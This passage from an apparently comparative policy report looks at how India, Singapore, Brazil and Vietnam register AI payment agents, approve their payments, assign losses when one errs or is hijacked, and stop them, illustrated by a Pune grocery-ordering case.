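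A person can also be on the list but unable to collect the benefit because authentication fails. Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2020), in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*, studied a randomised introduction of fingerprint checks at ration shops in Jharkhand. The checks did not measurably reduce theft from the programme. Among the 23% of beneficiaries who had not linked Aadhaar to their ration card beforehand, the value of food received fell by about 10%.

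In 2018 UIDAI's chief executive told the Supreme Court that about 88% of authentications for government services succeeded. The government argued that a failed match need not mean a lost benefit, since people can try again, use another method or show other identification. States had also been instructed in October 2017 not to refuse food because of a failed match. The other 12% should therefore not be counted as people denied food. But the Jharkhand results suggest that these safeguards do not always work at the ration shop, where the shopkeeper decides whether to offer an alternative.

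A state agent should therefore not stop a benefit until an official has contacted the person. At Haryana's 2023 pension of ₹2,750 a month, stopping payments before contacting people withheld about ₹12.1 crore from 44,050 eligible pensioners for each month they went unpaid. Paying the other 19,303 people for one more month would have cost about ₹5.3 crore, even if all of them were ineligible.

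## How Singapore, Brazil and Vietnam handle the same tasks

Singapore, Brazil and Vietnam also run national payment and identity systems, and each has started on a different part of governing AI agents. Singapore has published guidance for companies that use agents. Brazil authorises the companies that start payments from other people's accounts. Vietnam has passed an identity law whose draft covered software as well as people.

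### Singapore

In January 2026 Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates telecoms and media, published a governance framework for agentic AI. IMDA asks companies to limit an agent's powers before using it, make people accountable for it, test and monitor it, and tell its users enough to use it responsibly. Otsuka and colleagues list the framework alongside the national cybersecurity agency's October 2025 document on securing agents, which covers identity spoofing.

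The framework is voluntary, but companies remain legally responsible for what their agents do. IMDA recommends that a person approve important steps, such as payments and irreversible actions, and warns that people tend to trust automated systems too much. The deployer decides which steps need approval. For the Pune errands, it could let the agent reorder rice but require approval for any change to the medicines. If it required no approval at all, it would go against IMDA's advice but would not break a rule.

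IMDA also recommends giving each agent its own identity within a company's systems, tied to a person or department. Singpass, the national digital identity, is for individuals, and the related Corppass service lets companies authorise named employees to deal with the government. Neither gives software an account, so an agent using someone's Singpass login would look like that person.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank, regulates payments. Since December 2024, its rules have assigned losses from certain phishing scams in a fixed order. The customer's bank pays if it neglected a listed duty, such as sending alerts in real time. If the bank met all its duties but the telecom company neglected its own, the telecom company pays. If both complied, the customer bears the loss.

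This is easy to apply because each company's duties are specific, but it covers only people who enter their credentials on a fake website or app. If hidden text misled the agent, the user would have to rely on MAS's broader e-payment guidelines, which tell banks to cover unauthorised losses of up to S$1,000 caused by a third party, provided the user kept their access codes secret. As in India, the dispute would be over whether a payment made by the user's own agent was unauthorised.

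### Brazil

Brazil's central bank operates and regulates Pix, the instant payment system it launched in November 2020. Under a related scheme, Open Finance, customers can let one company fetch their data from another or start a payment from an account held elsewhere. A company that starts payments needs the central bank's authorisation even if it never holds the money. Google's Brazilian payments company has this authorisation, whereas RBI regards Google Pay in India as only an app provider.

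A deployer whose agent started Pix payments itself would therefore need authorisation, which would bring it under the central bank's supervision. It could avoid this by working with an authorised company. The central bank would then supervise that company but not the one that designed the agent, much as in India.

In the basic version, the payment initiator sends the payee and amount to the user's bank, and the user confirms them in the bank's app. Since 2025, users can also link a phone to their account once and approve later payments with a fingerprint or face. This is quicker, but a person still has to approve each payment. Brazil's Pix Automático allows payments without that step. It resembles UPI AutoPay and suits regular bills better than purchases by an agent that compares six shops.

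If a payment involves fraud or a failure in the banks' systems, the user can ask their bank to use Brazil's Special Return Mechanism (MED in Portuguese). The user has 80 days to report the payment, while RBI's new rules allow five days when a third party is at fault. The recipient's bank then freezes whatever money is left while the two banks investigate.

Suppose a hijacked agent pays a fraudster the equivalent of ₹4,000, and the fraudster quickly moves ₹3,000 to another account. Under the original MED, only the remaining ₹1,000 could be recovered immediately. Since February 2026 banks have had to trace money through later accounts, so the user might recover some of the ₹3,000 too. But MED refunds users only from the fraudster's money, so it recovers nothing once the fraudster has withdrawn the cash. The user would then have to claim against the bank. Brazil's Superior Court of Justice holds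 banks strictly liable for fraud that forms part of the ordinary risks of banking.

MED does not cover disputes over purchases, so it would not help with the 40 kg of rice. Brazilian consumer law, however, lets a consumer who buys online cancel within seven days of delivery, without giving a reason, and get a full refund. The user could send back the unopened rice, so nobody would have to decide whether the agent had made a mistake or whose act the order was.

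Brazil's consumer code also makes companies liable for defective services without proof of negligence, and lets judges shift the burden of proof to the company. An AI bill that the Senate passed in December 2024 would keep consumers' claims under that code and let judges shift the burden in other AI cases. The bill went to the Chamber of Deputies, where a special committee took it up in 2025.

### Vietnam

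Vietnam's National Assembly passed the Law on Electronic Identification and Authentication on 20 November 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to VnExpress' *Tài khoản mạng xã hội phải được xác thực danh tính* (2026). Lawmakers moved fast, as the bill joined the assembly's agenda only after the government approved a resolution on 11 May (Biometric Update, *Vietnam considers digital identity law for assets, data and transactions*).

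The Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, wrote the law. Its July draft, set out in Bộ Công an's *Bản so sánh, thuyết minh nội dung dự thảo Luật Định danh* (2026), would let almost anything have an electronic identity. Vietnam Law Magazine's *Draft law seeks to create digital identities* lists products, data files, software and property rights among the examples. The ministry revised the draft before the vote, so the final law may differ in detail. According to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Luật Định danh và xác thực điện tử* (2026), one of the law's principles is to identify accurately every "đối tượng" in a transaction. The word can mean a person or a thing, so it is broad enough to cover software.

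VCI Legal's *Ministry of Public Security seeks public comments on the Draft Law* distinguishes identification codes issued by the state from those issued by qualified companies. Under the draft, a shopping agent would probably get its code from a company, which would copy the agent's details to a national database. The state would issue codes in more sensitive cases, such as high-risk products. An agent could have several company codes, but each later one would have to be linked to the first, so a deployer could not escape an agent's history by registering it again.

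The draft also requires an agent's identity to be linked to everyone who owns or lawfully manages it. Whoever authenticates the agent in a transaction must check that link too, so a grocer in Hanoi would know which company to hold responsible if the agent misbehaved.

The link would provide less information about the user, since the developer may own the model and the deployer may manage the agent, while the person buying rice does neither. A separate rule would tie each identified transaction to all its participants, which could add the user's name. The record would still show only that the user took part, not that they had asked for 4 kg of rice.

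The ministry's draft goes further on authentication than RBI, which treats every factor as a credential of the customer. The draft accepts a digital characteristic that is inseparable from the thing being identified, so software could prove its own identity, perhaps with a fingerprint of its code. The draft also prohibits lending an electronic identity, so a user who gave an agent their own login might be breaking the law.

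The company issuing the code would have to record when and why any of an agent's identity details changed. It chooses which details to include, so the record would show model updates only if the company included the model version. Authentication results would be kept for at least five years and could serve as evidence in court. The logs would also go to the national system. They would leave out the contents of each transaction, but the authorities could still use them to see when and where someone's agent had been active.

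The draft lets the owner or manager suspend an identity, which makes it invalid for any transaction. Courts and other authorities can also order a suspension, and the issuer can impose one if it finds that someone altered or misused the identity details. An agent that misreads 4 kg as 40 kg has not altered or misused those details, so the issuer might have no grounds to suspend its identity. NPCI's rule on withdrawing links after suspected tampering has the same weakness.

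Two days before the vote, a deputy minister told lawmakers that identity companies would not need a licence, according to Báo Điện tử Chính phủ's *Tiếp thu, chỉnh lý, hoàn thiện dự án Luật Định danh* (2026). Instead, they must meet set conditions, which the state checks afterwards. Electronic identities must be stored in Vietnam. On the day of the vote, the assembly also passed a data security law that will place risk-based controls on the use of foreign platforms to process data. A deployer that relies on an American model would also have to comply with that law.

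Vietnam's identity rules do not settle who pays for a wrong purchase. In September a lawmaker proposed that identity companies share liability when a technical flaw causes a false authentication (Dân trí, *Ai phải chịu trách nhiệm nếu AI sai sót khi xác thực*, 2026). That would not cover the rice purchase, because the authentication was correct. The country's AI law, in force since March 2026, makes deployers of high-risk systems compensate people for harm even when everyone followed the rules. A grocery agent is unlikely to count as high-risk, though one that reorders medicines might.

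### The Pune case in four countries

Where the table has "no rule found", general contract or consumer law may still give the user a claim. The entries on registering and stopping agents in Vietnam are based on the July draft.

| | India | Singapore | Brazil | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who registers the agent? | NPCI approves linked software; its agent register is only planned | No rule found | No rule found for agents; the central bank authorises payment initiators | An identity company, or the state in sensitive cases |
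| What does the user approve? | A linked agent, reserved funds or a mandate, each with limits | No rule found; IMDA recommends approval of important steps | Each payment, or a recurring payment to one payee | No rule found for agents; larger transfers need the user's biometrics |
| Who pays first if the agent buys 40 kg of rice? | Probably the user | No rule found | The grocer, if the user cancels within seven days | No rule found |
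| Who pays first if a fraudster hijacks the agent? | The bank, if a third party was at fault and the user reports in time | The bank, up to S$1,000, if the payment counts as unauthorised | The fraudster, as far as the money can be traced; otherwise possibly the bank | No rule found |
| Who can stop the agent? | The user, the banks and NPCI | The user, by blocking the account with the bank's "kill switch" | The user, by withdrawing consent; the central bank, by acting against the initiator | Its owner or manager, the identity company in some cases, and the authorities |

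The European Union and the United States have no complete answer either. The EU's AI Act classifies systems by risk but, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, does not assign responsibility when an agent exceeds its mandate. A new EU directive makes producers liable for defective software without proof of negligence and, as Blycha and colleagues note, takes account of a product's ability to keep learning. But it does not cover purely financial losses such as the rice. The US has no federal law on AI identity. Its rules on electronic transfers treat a payment as authorised if the customer gave the payer the card or code, until the customer tells the bank that the payer is no longer authorised. This would be harsh on a user who shared a PIN with a software agent. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over allegedly inadequate safeguards, but the case concerns cyberattacks rather than shopping.

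### What other countries could copy from India

India's most unusual advantage is that it can settle the rules before agents spread, because NPCI sets them for all of UPI and RBI can hold back a launch. Apetrei (2026), in *India prepares agentic payments rollout on UPI network*, expected the Unified Agent Protocol to make UPI one of the first national payment systems to formally support agents, but the protocol remains on hold.

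Brazil could do the same. In June 2020 its central bank halted payments through WhatsApp about a week after they began, and it did not authorise transfers between users until March 2021. Singapore is moving closer to India's arrangement, since MAS and the banks announced in 2025 that a single non-profit company would take over the national payment schemes. Vietnam's central bank could restrict an agent's payments, but it would have to work with the police ministry, which runs the new identity system.

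Delaying a launch works best when people have few other ways to pay. In India, a delay on UPI affects most everyday purchases. Where shoppers mostly use cards, or several competing payment networks as in the US, a delay on one system may move agents to another.

Other parts of India's approach, such as UPI Circle's separate ID for linked software, do not depend on a dominant system. Brazil could add a similar ID fairly easily, because initiators already send their requests to the user's bank and an extra field could identify the agent. Reserve Pay is even easier to copy, because it resembles the hold a hotel places on a guest's card.

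The actual limits are harder to transfer. A cap of ₹15,000 a month may suit groceries in Pune but be far too low in Singapore. NPCI has not published agent error rates that would help another country choose its own cap.

RBI's compensation scheme for small frauds is harder to copy than it looks because the central bank pays about three-quarters of the cost. If another country's central bank did not contribute, its banks would have to pay more than four times as much for the same protection, or offer customers less.
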